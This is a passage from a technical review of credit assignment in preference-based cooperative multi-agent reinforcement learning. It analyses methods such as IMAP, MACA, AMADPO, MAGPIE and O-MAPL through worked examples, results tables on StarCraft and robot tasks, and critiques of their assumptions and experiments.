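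The loss is greatest when the teammate acts quickly. If agent 2 collects the prize 20 steps after the door opens, the opening is worth 0.82 to the team, and agent 1's published advantage rises by about 0.62. The critic's value drops so late that the shrinking weights remove much of the drop.

Preference learning may also assign some of the reward to the opening itself. If agent 1 received 0.25 for opening and agent 2 received 0.75 for collecting, agent 1's advantage would be about 0.29, enough to outweigh the cost. IMAP's regulariser encourages such spreading, which may partly explain why local advantages still beat a shared advantage in the paper's StarCraft tests. But the early share could still go to the wrong agent.

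Standard MAPPO's shared advantage is noisy but doesn't have this problem. It rises by 0.99 when the door opens, at any $\lambda$, because the team's reward for the prize cancels the drop in the critic's value.

### Agents that do nothing

A shared reward also goes to agents that contribute nothing. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes agents that behave badly but receive positive rewards for the good behaviour of others. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem.

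An agent can also become idle because its attempts to help make things worse at first. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, traces this explanation to the 2017 paper on VDN. Once one agent has learned a useful policy, a second agent's exploration may disrupt it. Suppose agent 1 wins 80 per cent of its battles alone, and agent 2's clumsy first attempts to help reduce this to 60 per cent. Because its attempts lower the win rate, agent 2 learns to stay out of the way, even if the two could win 95 per cent together after practice. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) adds that agents struggle to tell a teammate's exploration from chance events in the environment, especially when their views are limited.

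Splitting the reward among agents should help, but it doesn't remove the problem. An agent's local Q-function takes its observation as an input, and a unit that watches a battle from a safe corner may see the enemies disappear, which is a good predictor of victory. A reward model can therefore credit that unit with part of the win, which reinforces returning to the corner.

*Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) proposes a test for idle agents that looks for a causal link from each agent's observations to the team's reward. The test uses amortized causal discovery, a method that learns to detect causal links in time series. Their later paper, *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023), uses the result to penalise idle agents and reports that both the team's performance and the individual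 agents' abilities improved.

A link between an agent's observations and the reward is weaker evidence that the agent contributed than a link between its actions and the reward. The unit in the corner could pass an observation-based test if its view tracks the battle closely enough. Standing still can be the right choice, as when agent 2 waits while agent 1 opens the door. Penalising agent 2 for every idle step would teach it to move unnecessarily.

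### Changing one action and running the episode again

The most direct way to test credit is to restore a saved state, replace one agent's action, let the episode run to its end, and compare the team's average return with that of unchanged reruns. If the learned advantage and the average returns rank the two actions in opposite orders, the credit is wrong.

The teammates must be free to react after the change. If the tester replays their recorded actions instead, agent 2 will walk into a shut door, and in other tasks a teammate that would have covered for the missing action won't be able to. The test should compare advantages as well as local rewards, because in the door calculation the local rewards are reasonable and the error appears only when IMAP turns them into advantages.

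The test needs many reruns because outcomes vary by chance. With a win rate of about 50 per cent and 400 reruns of each version, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 percentage points. This is enough to detect a change of 10 points, but one action in a long battle may change the win rate by only 1 point, and detecting that with the same confidence would take 40,000 reruns of each version. Using the same random numbers in both versions can reduce the noise, at least until the episodes diverge. Replacing an agent's behaviour for a whole episode, for example by making it stand still, takes less computation. This identifies idle agents well, but it doesn't show which of an agent's actions mattered.

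A result of zero shows that the agent's action did no better or worse than the replacement, but a third action might have helped a great deal. If an agent seems idle, the tester should therefore try several replacements, including actions from a separately trained policy.

### Comparing with known contributions

In a test task where the designer knows the true reward, they can compare the learned credit with a formal measure of each agent's contribution. One such measure, the difference reward, is the team's result minus its result without the agent. Another, the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, is the average amount an agent adds when the agents join the team one at a time, taken over all possible orders.

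The two measures disagree when agents depend on or duplicate each other. In each row below, the team earns 1 with both agents present.

| Situation | Difference rewards | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents are necessary | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Either agent would be enough | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Only agent 1 matters | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

In the middle row, difference rewards give neither agent any credit, although the team would fail if both were missing. Shapley values always add up to the team's result, so they are the better standard for checking how a reward is divided. Difference rewards are closer to what an agent needs for learning, because they measure how its own choice changed the result with the other agents' actions held fixed.

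Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require the team's result for every possible group of agents. Ten agents form 1,024 groups, including the empty one, and 20 agents form more than a million. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that random sampling reduces the computation but gives up some of the Shapley value's properties, such as symmetry, which guarantees equal credit for equal contributions. Calculating Shapley values also requires a definition of an agent's absence. Making a StarCraft unit stand idle may give a different answer from removing it from the map, because an idle unit can still absorb enemy fire.

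Because the comparisons don't determine how reward is split between agents, the tester shouldn't expect the learned rewards to match either measure in size. A fairer test is whether each agent's advantages rank its own actions correctly. If they don't, that agent will learn the wrong behaviour, whatever its average reward.

### Weights and random seeds

A quick inspection of the mixing weights shows whether any are negative or close to zero. A weight alone is a poor measure of an agent's importance, so it is better to multiply the weight by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values in the same state. If this product is close to zero almost everywhere, the agent's choice of action has almost no effect on the model's output. The agent may be idle, it may never have varied its behaviour in the data, or its contribution may depend on matching a teammate.

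Training the reward model several times on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then scoring the same states and actions with each model, helps detect arbitrary splits. If the models agree on the team's reward but rank an agent's choices differently, the comparisons have not determined that agent's share. If they disagree on the team's reward, the problem arises before credit is split among agents, from too little data or from how reward is placed over time.

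Training runs with different seeds can agree on the wrong credit. In the matching game, every additive model gives both directions the same value. In the door example, agent 1's advantage comes out at 0.059 every time.

### Counting the rewards an agent can influence

The door problem arises because agent 1 ignores agent 2's reward. Giving every agent the whole team's reward solves it, but each agent's signal then includes noise from teammates it can't affect. In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) look for a compromise between individual and team rewards in tasks where each agent has a known local reward.

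Le and Ta's dependence graph records which agents can influence which others at each step. The algorithm uses it to calculate the first meeting time, the earliest step at which an agent's action could have affected a particular teammate, either directly or through others. The agent's gradient then includes that teammate's rewards only from the meeting time onwards. Le and Ta prove that this doesn't change the expected gradient for the team's return, because the action can't have influenced the earlier rewards.

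In the door example, opening the door affects agent 2's situation one step later. Agent 1's action therefore gets credit for the prize, worth $0.99 \times 1 = 0.99$, so a penalty of 0.1 no longer deters agent 1 from opening it. If agent 2 had earned a separate reward at the first step, agent 1 wouldn't get credit for it.

Leaving out irrelevant rewards reduces noise, and the benefit grows with the size of the team. Le and Ta derive upper bounds on the number of samples needed for learning. If the agents never affect each other, the bound with the graph is lower by a factor proportional to the number of agents. The advantage disappears if every agent immediately affects every other agent, because the method then becomes ordinary learning from the team's reward.

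The graph is usually unknown, so Le and Ta also learn it from data. They train one network to predict agent 1's action from agent 1's own state, and another that is also given agent 2's state before and after the action. If the second network's uncertainty is less than 90 per cent of the first's, the algorithm draws an edge from agent 1 to agent 2. In the door team, the change in agent 2's view would reveal that agent 1 had opened the door. Since a learned graph contains mistakes, the algorithm still counts the contributions of unconnected teammates, but at a weight of $1 - \lambda$, which is 5 per cent in the experiments.

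Le and Ta tested the learned graph in Level-Based Foraging, a grid world where agents pick up food. Each agent and piece of food has a level, and agents can collect a piece only if their combined level is at least as high as the food's. In three of the six scenarios, at least two agents had to cooperate, but only the highest-level one got the reward, so selfish learners had little reason to help. The table gives the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) for MAPPO and for IPPO, a variant in which each agent learns its own critic.

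| Rewards in each agent's gradient | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Its own only | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| The whole team's | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Those selected by the learned graph | 0.89 | 0.85 |

A graph built by hand from the distances between agents did only slightly better than the learned one. But the learned graph brought no improvement in SMAClite, a simplified version of the StarCraft battles. Le and Ta connect this to their assumption that an agent's local state reveals who can affect it, which fails when a new unit comes into view. The learned graph also captures only the effects of teammates' actions, so it can miss cases where their position or health matters more.

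IMAP has to infer its local rewards from comparisons. A dependence graph could in principle still help, and it might also repair the arbitrary splits. If agent 1 counts agent 2's weighted reward as well as its own, adding $f(s)$ to one and subtracting it from the other doesn't change the sum. Before the meeting time the two terms don't cancel, but agent 1's action can't yet have changed anything that both agents observe, so the expected gradient still doesn't change. Le and Ta's experiments don't test this combination, and errors in a learned graph would compound errors in a learned reward.

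### Judging agents alone and in groups

Zhao and Xie observe that some rewards require one agent and others require several. In their example, agents A, B and C carry a fridge together while D does nothing, and A may be carrying a backpack at the same time. They define the level of a reward as the number of agents needed to obtain it. Their method, MACA, combines judgements at three levels.

Each judgement compares the Q-value of the joint action with a counterfactual baseline, which is the average Q-value when some agents resample their actions from their policies and the others keep theirs. In the matching game, suppose both agents go left 90 per cent of the time, but this time agent 1 went right and agent 2 went left. The Q-value of this joint action is 0.

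- If only agent 1 chooses again, the team matches 90 per cent of the time, so agent 1's advantage is −0.9.
- If only agent 2 chooses again, the team matches 10 per cent of the time, so agent 2's advantage is −0.1.
- If both choose again, the team matches with probability $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$, so the shared advantage is −0.82 for both.

The individual baselines assign most of the blame to agent 1, which broke the convention. The joint baseline, which MAPPO uses, assigns both agents equal blame. MACA adds a third baseline in which an agent and the teammates most closely related to it, according to the critic's attention weights, choose again together. It then mixes the three baselines using weights that depend on the state. An evolutionary search adjusts the network that sets these mixing weights, favouring settings that increase return more.

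None of the baselines depends on the agent's own action, so they don't bias the expected gradient. Their main effect is on how noisy it is. This makes the size of MACA's gains on SMACv2 surprising. Over five seeds per map, the average win rates in per cent were:

| Map | MACA | MAPPO | Individual baseline only (COMA) | Sum of local values (PPO-Sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 79.0 | 56.5 | 2.0 | 32.5 |
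| Terran, 5 against 5 | 74.4 | 50.5 | 7.0 | 44.1 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 63.4 | 42.3 | 4.5 | 32.8 |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 75.8 | 53.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 75.0 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 33.1 |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 62.9 | 39.8 | 1.0 | 21.3 |

COMA, the method that assigns credit most specifically to each agent, hardly won at all. Zhao and Xie cite an earlier suggestion that it comes to prefer actions that are safe with a badly coordinated partner. Whatever the cause, a signal that isolates each agent's contribution in theory can be nearly useless in training.

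The evidence doesn't support a general rule against adding up local values. PPO-Sum, which does this, did worse than MAPPO on all six maps, and also did worse than PPO-Mix, a version with a more flexible mixer. These results fit the idea that sums miss important teamwork. But on four older StarCraft maps where every unit is a marine, the sum beat the flexible mixer by up to 47 points.

To see which part of MACA produced its gain, Zhao and Xie removed its baselines one at a time on the 10-against-10 Protoss map. The win rate fell from 75.8 per cent to 61.9 without the individual baseline, 65.0 without the joint baseline and 52.5 without the baseline for related teammates. With only the joint baseline, which is equivalent to MAPPO with MACA's attention-based critic, it was 55.8 per cent, so the new critic alone explains little of the gain. The win rates of some variants differed by more than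 10 points between runs, so their exact order is uncertain.

These teams learned from StarCraft's standard dense reward for damage, kills and victories, so their win rates aren't comparable with IMAP's and don't show how MACA would perform with a reward learned from verdicts. No method can give the agents credit for a match that the reward model doesn't represent. If an additive reward model gives every combination in the matching game a value of 0.5, all the Q-values are equal, every baseline equals the Q-value, and the advantage is zero at every level.

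## Asking for judgements about individual agents

Whole-team comparisons don't determine each agent's share of the credit, so the learner has to rely on assumptions to divide it. The alternative is to ask the judge about individual agents. For the door team, a judge could say whether agent 1 or agent 2 contributed more at the first step, or whether agent 1 did better in this attempt than in another. These two judgements give the learner different information and require different knowledge from the judge.

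### Ranking the agents within an attempt

*DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024) adds comparisons between agents to the usual comparisons between trajectories, and a language model supplies the labels. *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. GPT-4o ranks the agents' actions at every step of a segment, which is a run of consecutive steps from an episode. The labels train a reward function for each agent, and an ordinary learning algorithm then trains the policies on those rewards.

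A label of this kind can help determine how to split reward between agents when whole-team comparisons can't. In the earlier example, agent 1 earned 0.402 for opening the door and agent 2 earned 0.005 for waiting, but rewards of −0.588 for agent 1 and 1.985 for agent 2 fitted the team comparisons equally well. If a judge says that agent 1 contributed more at this step, and the learner applies the Bradley-Terry model to the two agents' rewards, the label has a probability of 0.60 under the first split and only 0.07 under the second. Training would therefore favour the first.

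The judge's task is harder, though, because to rank opening above waiting at the first step, it must predict that the open door will lead to the prize. A ranking also has no zero point, so it doesn't show whether an agent helped or harmed the team. If both agents do harm, one still comes first, and if two agents must lift something together, one may come last even though the team needed it.

Learning requires knowing which of an agent's own actions are better, and a ranking of agents gives this only indirectly. A ranking works well enough for five identical marines because they can share one reward function, so a label that ranks one marine's attack above another's retreat also compares attacking with retreating. When the agents are of different kinds, a ranking may show only that one role matters more than another. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) make this objection to DPM in *Multi-Agent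 Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*. One of their tasks has a speaker that can only send messages and a listener that can only move, and it is hard to say whether a message was better than a step to the left.

They raise the same objection to the method for swarms of unmanned boats proposed in *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They add that the method uses the true reward as an extra training signal, which defeats the purpose when nobody can write that reward down.

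Kang and colleagues tested DPM on StarCraft battles and report significant improvements over their baselines when rewards are sparse.

### Comparing an agent with itself

In AMADPO, Kou and colleagues ask the judge which of two segments was better for the team and, for each agent, in which segment that agent did better. These judgements can disagree, because the team may do better in the segment where agent 3 played worse. A learner that has only the team judgement will then teach agent 3 to repeat its worse play.

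AMADPO first trains a network that gives each agent a score for each segment. The network has to predict both the team's label and the agents' own labels. A softmax turns the scores within a segment into weights that add up to 1:

$$\omega_i = \frac{e^{\rho_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j/\tau}}$$

where $\rho_i$ is agent $i$'s score and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. For the losing segment, AMADPO reverses the signs of the scores, so the worst agents get the largest weights.

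It then trains the policies directly, without a reward. Let $d_i(\sigma)$ be a distance that shrinks as agent $i$'s policy makes its actions in segment $\sigma$ more likely, and let $D(\sigma) = \sum_i \omega_i d_i(\sigma)$. With $\sigma^+$ for the winning segment and $\sigma^-$ for the losing one, the loss is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{-D(\sigma^+)}}{e^{-D(\sigma^+)} + \lambda_p\, e^{-D(\sigma^-)}}$$

Minimising it pulls the policies towards the winning segment and pushes them away from the losing one. The parameter $\lambda_p$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the push. The table shows the case where agent 3 plays badly in the winning segment and well in the losing one, using invented scores and $\tau = 1$.

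| | Score in the win | Weight of the pull | Score in the loss | Weight of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0.47 | −1 | 0.47 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0.47 | −1 | 0.47 |
| Agent 3 | −1 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |

Without the reversal, agent 3's good play would receive 79 per cent of the push. Kou and colleagues tested the reversal on two maps with two datasets each, and it raised the average return by 1.9 to 3.4 points.

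All the weights in AMADPO are positive, so the loss never pulls agent 3 towards its good play in the losing segment. It only pushes agent 3 away from that play less strongly. Their claim that AMADPO learns from good agents in both segments is therefore only partly true. Agent 3 has to learn from other pairs, in which it played well on the winning side.

The weights also depend on how the agents' scores compare with each other, although the labels contain no such comparison. Adding 2 to agent 3's score in both segments doesn't change the prediction of its own label, or the team's prediction if the network averages the agents' scores. But it gives all three agents a score of 1 in the winning segment, and so a weight of a third each. Sharing one scoring function among identical units limits how freely one agent's scores can shift in this way. The scores of units of different types can shift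 more freely, because the network can tell the types apart.

### What AMADPO's tests can show

Kou and colleagues used scripts as judges. They built teams for 12 StarCraft maps by mixing agents from better and worse policies, and made two datasets per map. Each dataset had 500 labelled pairs and 3,000 unlabelled ones, which the trained network then labelled. The scripts labelled teams by the true reward and individual agents by the quality of the policies that controlled them. An agent's label therefore does not measure how well it played in that segment, and an agent with a better policy may play poorly among weak teammates.

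The table shows returns averaged over all 24 datasets. The ICQ algorithm learns from stored team data. CPL learns policies directly from preferences but has neither AMADPO's scoring network nor its agent weights.

| Method | Average return | Datasets on which AMADPO did better |
|---|---|---|
| AMADPO | 9.6 | – |
| ICQ with the true reward | 8.9 | 19 of 24 |
| CPL | 7.1 | 21 of 24 |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.3 | 24 of 24 |
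| ICQ with MAPT's learned reward | 4.6 | 21 of 24 |

AMADPO's lead over ICQ with the true reward is less surprising given that the labels for individual agents contain information that a single team reward doesn't. But the experiments don't isolate the value of those labels, because they don't include a version of AMADPO without them. Kou and colleagues also gave the labels to the reward models, including MAPT, the attention-based model of Zhu and colleagues, so the labels can't explain why AMADPO did so much better than ICQ with MAPT's reward.

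As further evidence against learning a reward first, Kou and colleagues plot MAPT's predicted reward against the true reward on MMM2, one of the hardest maps. The true reward lies between 0 and 1, while the predictions are on a scale from about −2 to 6. Kou and colleagues conclude that MAPT fails to reconstruct the true reward, although Zhu and colleagues had reported that its predictions closely resembled an expert's reward.

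A useful reward can differ from the true one at every step, so the plot alone doesn't prove that the learned reward is bad. On the MMM2 dataset of medium and poor agents, ICQ's return was 6.10 with MAPT's reward and 6.37 with the true one, a difference within the spread between runs. On the dataset of good and poor agents, the returns were 5.80 and 9.14, so the learned reward clearly did harm there. Checking how often MAPT ranks held-out pairs correctly would test the learned reward better than a plot of single steps.

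### One judge for each agent

Mu and colleagues' method, MAGPIE, replaces judgements of the whole team with judgements of individual agents. Each agent has its own judge, who sees two segments of equal length and picks the one in which that agent contributed more to the common goal. They argue that judging the whole team overloads the judge. In a team battle game, one person would have to assess attackers, defenders and supporters at once, and the labels would become noisy. A judge who follows a single agent has less to keep track of and never has to compare unlike agents.

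Mu and colleagues overstate how new the question is. They list AMADPO among the methods that judge whole teams, though it already compares each agent with itself. They also say that Zhang and colleagues compare agents with one another, but Zhang and colleagues use a separate label for each agent on every pair of trajectories.

A separate reward model $\hat{r}^i(s, \mathbf{a})$ is fitted to each judge's labels using the Bradley-Terry model. The models take the whole state and the joint action as input, so they can reward two agents for choosing matching actions, which a sum of single-action terms can't do. Shifting reward between agents depending on the state now also worsens the fit to the labels. For example, if agent 1 loses reward whenever the door is open, its returns will contradict its judge's labels.

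MAGPIE then adds the rewards up:

$$\hat{r}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i \hat{r}^i(s, \mathbf{a})$$

The sum replaces the environment's reward in QMIX, a value-decomposition method in which raising one agent's Q-value never lowers the team's. MAGPIE collects a judgement on every agent and merges the judgements into one number, which QMIX has to divide among the agents again. Merging has the benefit of giving agent 1 credit for the prize that agent 2 collects, which IMAP's local advantages largely miss. The judges' answers help mainly by making the team's reward dense, but they don't reduce the noise from teammates in each agent's learning signal.

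A regulariser discourages conflicts between the judges and the summed reward. When judge $i$ prefers a segment that the summed reward ranks lower, the loss grows by 0.02 times the gap between the two segments' summed returns.

During training, MAGPIE keeps collecting labels on new segments and recalculates the rewards of stored steps whenever the reward models change.

### How MAGPIE did with scripted judges

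No people took part in these experiments either. Each judge was a hand-written rule that scored both segments for one agent and preferred the higher total. Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on three small simulated tasks and a phone production line:

- In Simple-Spread, three identical agents cover three landmarks without colliding.
- In Simple-Speaker-Listener, a stationary speaker knows the target and tells a moving listener where to go.
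- In Simple-Reference, two agents have to reach their targets although each has only part of the information.
- The production line has three stages: mounting components, assembly and testing. One agent per stage picks a low, medium or high speed. Phones arrive at random, a stage that is too slow overflows its buffer, and higher speeds use more energy.

The true reward on the production line is 0.5 for each finished phone, minus 1 for each unit of overflow and minus 0.02 for each unit of energy, over 250 steps. The main baseline is QMIX with the true reward. The paper gives learning curves over five training runs but no table of final scores. On Simple-Spread, MAGPIE learned slightly more slowly than QMIX and ended marginally lower. On the other tasks, including the production line, the two ended at about the same level. MAGPIE also stayed close to QMIX on Simple-Spread with up to six agents.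 Segments of 3 to 20 steps all worked.

These results show that QMIX can learn from a reward recovered from comparisons, but not that MAGPIE removes the need to design rewards, because the rules are already dense rewards, one per agent. For example, the rule for the mounting stage counts that stage's efficiency and the whole line's output, and subtracts overflow at mounting and assembly. Whoever wrote it already knew that running mounting too fast makes assembly overflow.

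MAGPIE also beat MAPT and a standard method with a single team reward on Simple-Spread and the production line, but the labels put those two at a disadvantage. To imitate an overloaded human, Mu and colleagues gave the whole-team methods a random label whenever the agents' judges disagreed. Three judges who each chose a segment by an independent coin flip would disagree on 75 per cent of pairs. Real judges of one team will agree more often, but the paper doesn't give the rate. The comparison therefore assumes the overload that it is supposed to demonstrate. A fair comparison would have based the whole-team labels on each segment's true team reward, which was available in every task.

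The paper also tests MAGPIE with parts removed or changed. Learning failed when the local rewards were multiplied instead of added, and when ongoing label collection was removed. Removing the regulariser made training only slightly less stable. Mu and colleagues explain that their rules already count each agent's contribution to the team, so conflicts are rare.

### What a judge must already know

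MAGPIE's theory depends on how the judges' preferences relate to the team's success. Assumption 4 concerns a change in one agent's policy while its teammates keep theirs. If $J$ is the team's expected return and $\pi_{-i}$ the teammates' policies, agent $i$'s judge must prefer the segment $\sigma'$ from the new policy exactly when the change helps the team:

$$\sigma' \succ^i \sigma \iff J(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) > J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

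This is much of what credit assignment has to establish. The rerun test described earlier needs hundreds of reruns to answer the same question, but under Assumption 4 the judge answers it correctly from a single pair of segments, even though one of them may have gone well by luck.

Theorem 1 describes a search that tries every alternative policy for one agent at a time and keeps a change if that agent's judge prefers it. Each accepted change raises the team's return, so with finitely many policies the search must end at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can improve the return alone. Mu and colleagues present this as an idealised result, since the search requires infinitely long segments and a query for every candidate policy. The proof doesn't need a separate judge for each agent, because a single judge who always knew which team had the higher expected return would guide the search equally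 well.

A corollary allows finite segments if their returns always differ by at least some minimum amount. With rewards between −1 and 1, a minimum difference of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the segments need at least 528 steps. The experiments use segments of 3 to 20 steps. Mu and colleagues reply that the practical version doesn't need such long segments because it learns rewards, but it still learns those rewards from labels on short segments. If the prize comes 20 steps after the door opens, a judge who sees only three steps has to know in advance that opening the door was useful.

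The practical version also draws its pairs from stored play, so all the agents may have behaved differently between the two segments. Suppose agent 2 collects the prize in one segment and stands before a shut door in the other. Agent 2's judge will probably prefer the first, even though agent 1 caused the difference. AMADPO's labels have the same weakness.

Assumption 7 limits the side effects by requiring that when a change raises agent $i$'s own return, the other agents' combined return does not fall by as much. If the mounting stage gains 3 by speeding up and assembly loses 4 to overflow, the assumption fails and the summed reward drops by 1. The rule for the mounting stage subtracts assembly's overflow to guard against this, so here too the rule's author has done part of the credit assignment.

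Adding the rewards also requires them to be on a common scale. Suppose a change is worth +3 to one agent and −2 to another, so the sum is +1. If the second agent's model has learned its rewards at twice the true scale, the sum is −1 and the team learns to avoid a good change. Theorem 3 recovers each agent's reward only up to a scale and a constant, but Theorem 4 assumes that both are the same for every agent. Rules that never make mistakes reveal only the order of the segments, so the scale can't be learned from them.

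### A stable team can still be a bad one

According to Theorem 2, any policy that maximises the sum of perfectly learned rewards is a Nash equilibrium for the true reward. Such an equilibrium may still be poor for the team. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team gets a reward of 10 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium because neither agent can gain by switching alone, but it gives the team only a fifth of the reward it could get.

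MAGPIE's assumptions don't rule this outcome out, as a constructed example shows. It assumes that each agent always makes the same choice.

| Choices | True team reward | Agent 1's local reward | Agent 2's local reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Both B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whenever one agent changes its action to match the other's, the team's reward and both local rewards rise, so the judges meet Assumptions 4 and 7. But Assumption 4 doesn't cover a move from both choosing A to both choosing B, because two agents change at once. Agent 2's judge can therefore prefer B. The sum of the local rewards is highest when both choose B, and a learner that maximises it perfectly will earn 2 instead of 10.

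A single whole-team comparison between the two matches would show that A is better. This is a good reason to keep judgements about the whole team alongside those about individual agents, as AMADPO does.

Theorem 4 extends the guarantee to imperfect rewards. If each agent's learned reward is off by at most $\epsilon_r$ per step, no agent can gain more than $2n\epsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$ if it alone switches. With three agents, an error of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is 6, or 2 per cent of the largest possible return if local rewards are at most 1. According to the theorem, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The limit covers only an agent's gain from switching alone, so it doesn't bound the loss from settling on B.

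### What the labels cost

Agent-level questions multiply the number of labels. The table shows how many answers one pair of 50-step segments requires with five agents.

| Method | Team verdicts | Answers about agents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-team comparison | 1 | 0 |
| DPM | 1 | 100 rankings |
| AMADPO | 1 | 5 |
| MAGPIE | 0 | 5 |

Kou and colleagues count DPM's labels as $2T\binom{N}{2}$ for $N$ agents and segments of $T$ steps, which gives 1,000 here. That formula counts every pair of agents separately, but one ranking of five agents covers all ten pairs, so the judge gives 100 answers, one for each step of each segment. This is still far too many for people, and a language model also needs a detailed description of every environment.

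MAGPIE's total is harder to determine. Every 500 iterations, a round of labelling covers 300 pairs per agent, or 900 for a team of three. If an iteration is one 250-step episode of the production line, the paper's training budgets of 1 and 3 million steps imply 8 and 24 rounds, or 7,200 and 21,600 labels. At a minute per label, people would need 120 to 360 hours. Mu and colleagues report that MAGPIE takes at most about 1 per cent longer to train than QMIX, but that figure covers only computing time with scripted judges.

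The difficulty of the question matters as well as the number of labels, because people may make fewer mistakes on an easier question. None of these experiments measured how long people take to judge one agent instead of a team, or how often they get it right.

A practitioner can save labels by asking only about agents whose share of the credit is uncertain, for instance because reward models trained with different random seeds rank their choices differently. If two agents out of ten are uncertain in this way, each pair of episodes needs one judgement about the team and two about individual agents, instead of ten. The best pairs are those in which only the agent in question acted differently, because the judge then can't credit it with a teammate's work.

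## What the published experiments show

Bui and colleagues tested O-MAPL on stored episodes and IMAP on teams that learn as they play. They published O-MAPL at the peer-reviewed conference ICML 2025, while IMAP is still a working paper. All the scores below come from each system's designers.

### O-MAPL on stored episodes

Bui and colleagues took most of O-MAPL's episodes from datasets released with two earlier offline methods, OMIGA and ComaDICE. ComaDICE has only "medium" play for SMACv2, so they generated the "poor" and "expert" episodes for those maps themselves. They then compared O-MAPL with four other ways of using the same preference pairs:

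- Behaviour cloning copies the preferred episode in each pair and ignores the other one.
- Independent IPL runs inverse preference learning separately for each agent.
- IPL-VDN is O-MAPL with every mixing weight set to 1.
- SL-MARL works in two stages. It trains a reward network on the pairs, then uses OMIGA to train policies on that reward.

The table averages the published win rates, in per cent, over 19 StarCraft maps. Four are from the original SMAC and 15 from SMACv2.

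| Method | Rule-based labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| O-MAPL | 35.1 | 38.5 |
| IPL-VDN | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| Behaviour cloning | 25.8 | 29.9 |
| SL-MARL | 24.4 | 29.5 |
| Independent IPL | 22.8 | 26.6 |

O-MAPL had the highest win rate on 16 maps with rule-based labels and on 17 with GPT-4o's labels. It beat behaviour cloning by about 9 percentage points, which is a fair estimate of what it gains from inferring values instead of just copying the winners.

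The two-stage learner, SL-MARL, did no better on average than behaviour cloning. Much of this is due to one map, *corridor*, where SL-MARL won 49.0 per cent of its battles and behaviour cloning won 89.3 per cent. But even without *corridor*, SL-MARL's lead over behaviour cloning with rule-based labels would be less than one percentage point.

With the rule's labels, O-MAPL led SL-MARL by 4 points in battles of 5 against 5, 7 points at 10 against 10 and 18 points at 20 against 20. This widening would be expected if a reward for the whole joint action becomes harder to learn as teams grow. The pattern is weaker with GPT-4o's labels, where the leads were 6, 6 and 12 points. SL-MARL also trains its policies with a different algorithm, so the reward network may not be the only cause. The learned mixing weights explain little of the gap, since IPL-VDN doesn't use them and still beat SL-MARL by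 8 points with the rule's labels.

The published win rates have very large ± figures, such as 54.3 ± 24.2 for O-MAPL on the 5-against-5 Protoss map. These seem to reflect mostly luck within groups of four battles, rather than differences between training runs. On *6h_vs_8z*, where almost every method nearly always lost, independent IPL scored 0.2 ± 2.2. One win in 512 battles gives exactly these figures if the battles are grouped in fours, and three wins in separate groups give the 0.6 ± 3.8 reported for behaviour cloning. If this reading is right, the averages are more precise than they look, but the ± doesn't show how much they would change with retraining. The main text doesn't give the number of training runs either.

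The robot results are closer. The table shows average returns with rule-based labels.

| Method | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 808 | 1,304 | 4,120 |
| SL-MARL | 890 | 1,334 | 4,234 |
| IPL-VDN | 847 | 1,376 | 4,288 |
| O-MAPL | 1,114 ± 154 | 1,406 ± 164 | 4,382 ± 190 |

O-MAPL improved on behaviour cloning by 38 per cent on Hopper, but by only 8 per cent on Ant (a four-legged robot) and 6 per cent on HalfCheetah. On those two robots, its lead over IPL-VDN was well within the reported spread. Many of the preferred episodes come from experts, so copying them is already a good strategy.

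### IMAP on live play

Bui, Mai and Nguyen released IMAP in 2025 and have since revised the paper under a new title, *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In the main tests, each method learned from 10 million environment steps and got feedback only at the end of an episode. The researchers trained each method five times, ran 32 test episodes every 50,000 steps, and averaged the results of the last five rounds of tests.

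The tables compare MAPPO trained on the sparse reward, Online-IPL, SL-MAPPO and two versions of IMAP, all without a language model. Online-IPL fits a Q-function to comparisons and then imitates the actions it rates highly. One version of IMAP uses a shared advantage, as SL-MAPPO does, and the full version uses local advantages. The StarCraft results are win percentages. Where a method won any games, the standard deviation between runs was about 1 to 6 percentage points.

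| Map | MAPPO | Online-IPL | SL-MAPPO | IMAP, shared | IMAP, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.4 | 31.7 | 33.6 |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 32.0 | 32.5 | 38.1 | 45.3 | 46.8 |
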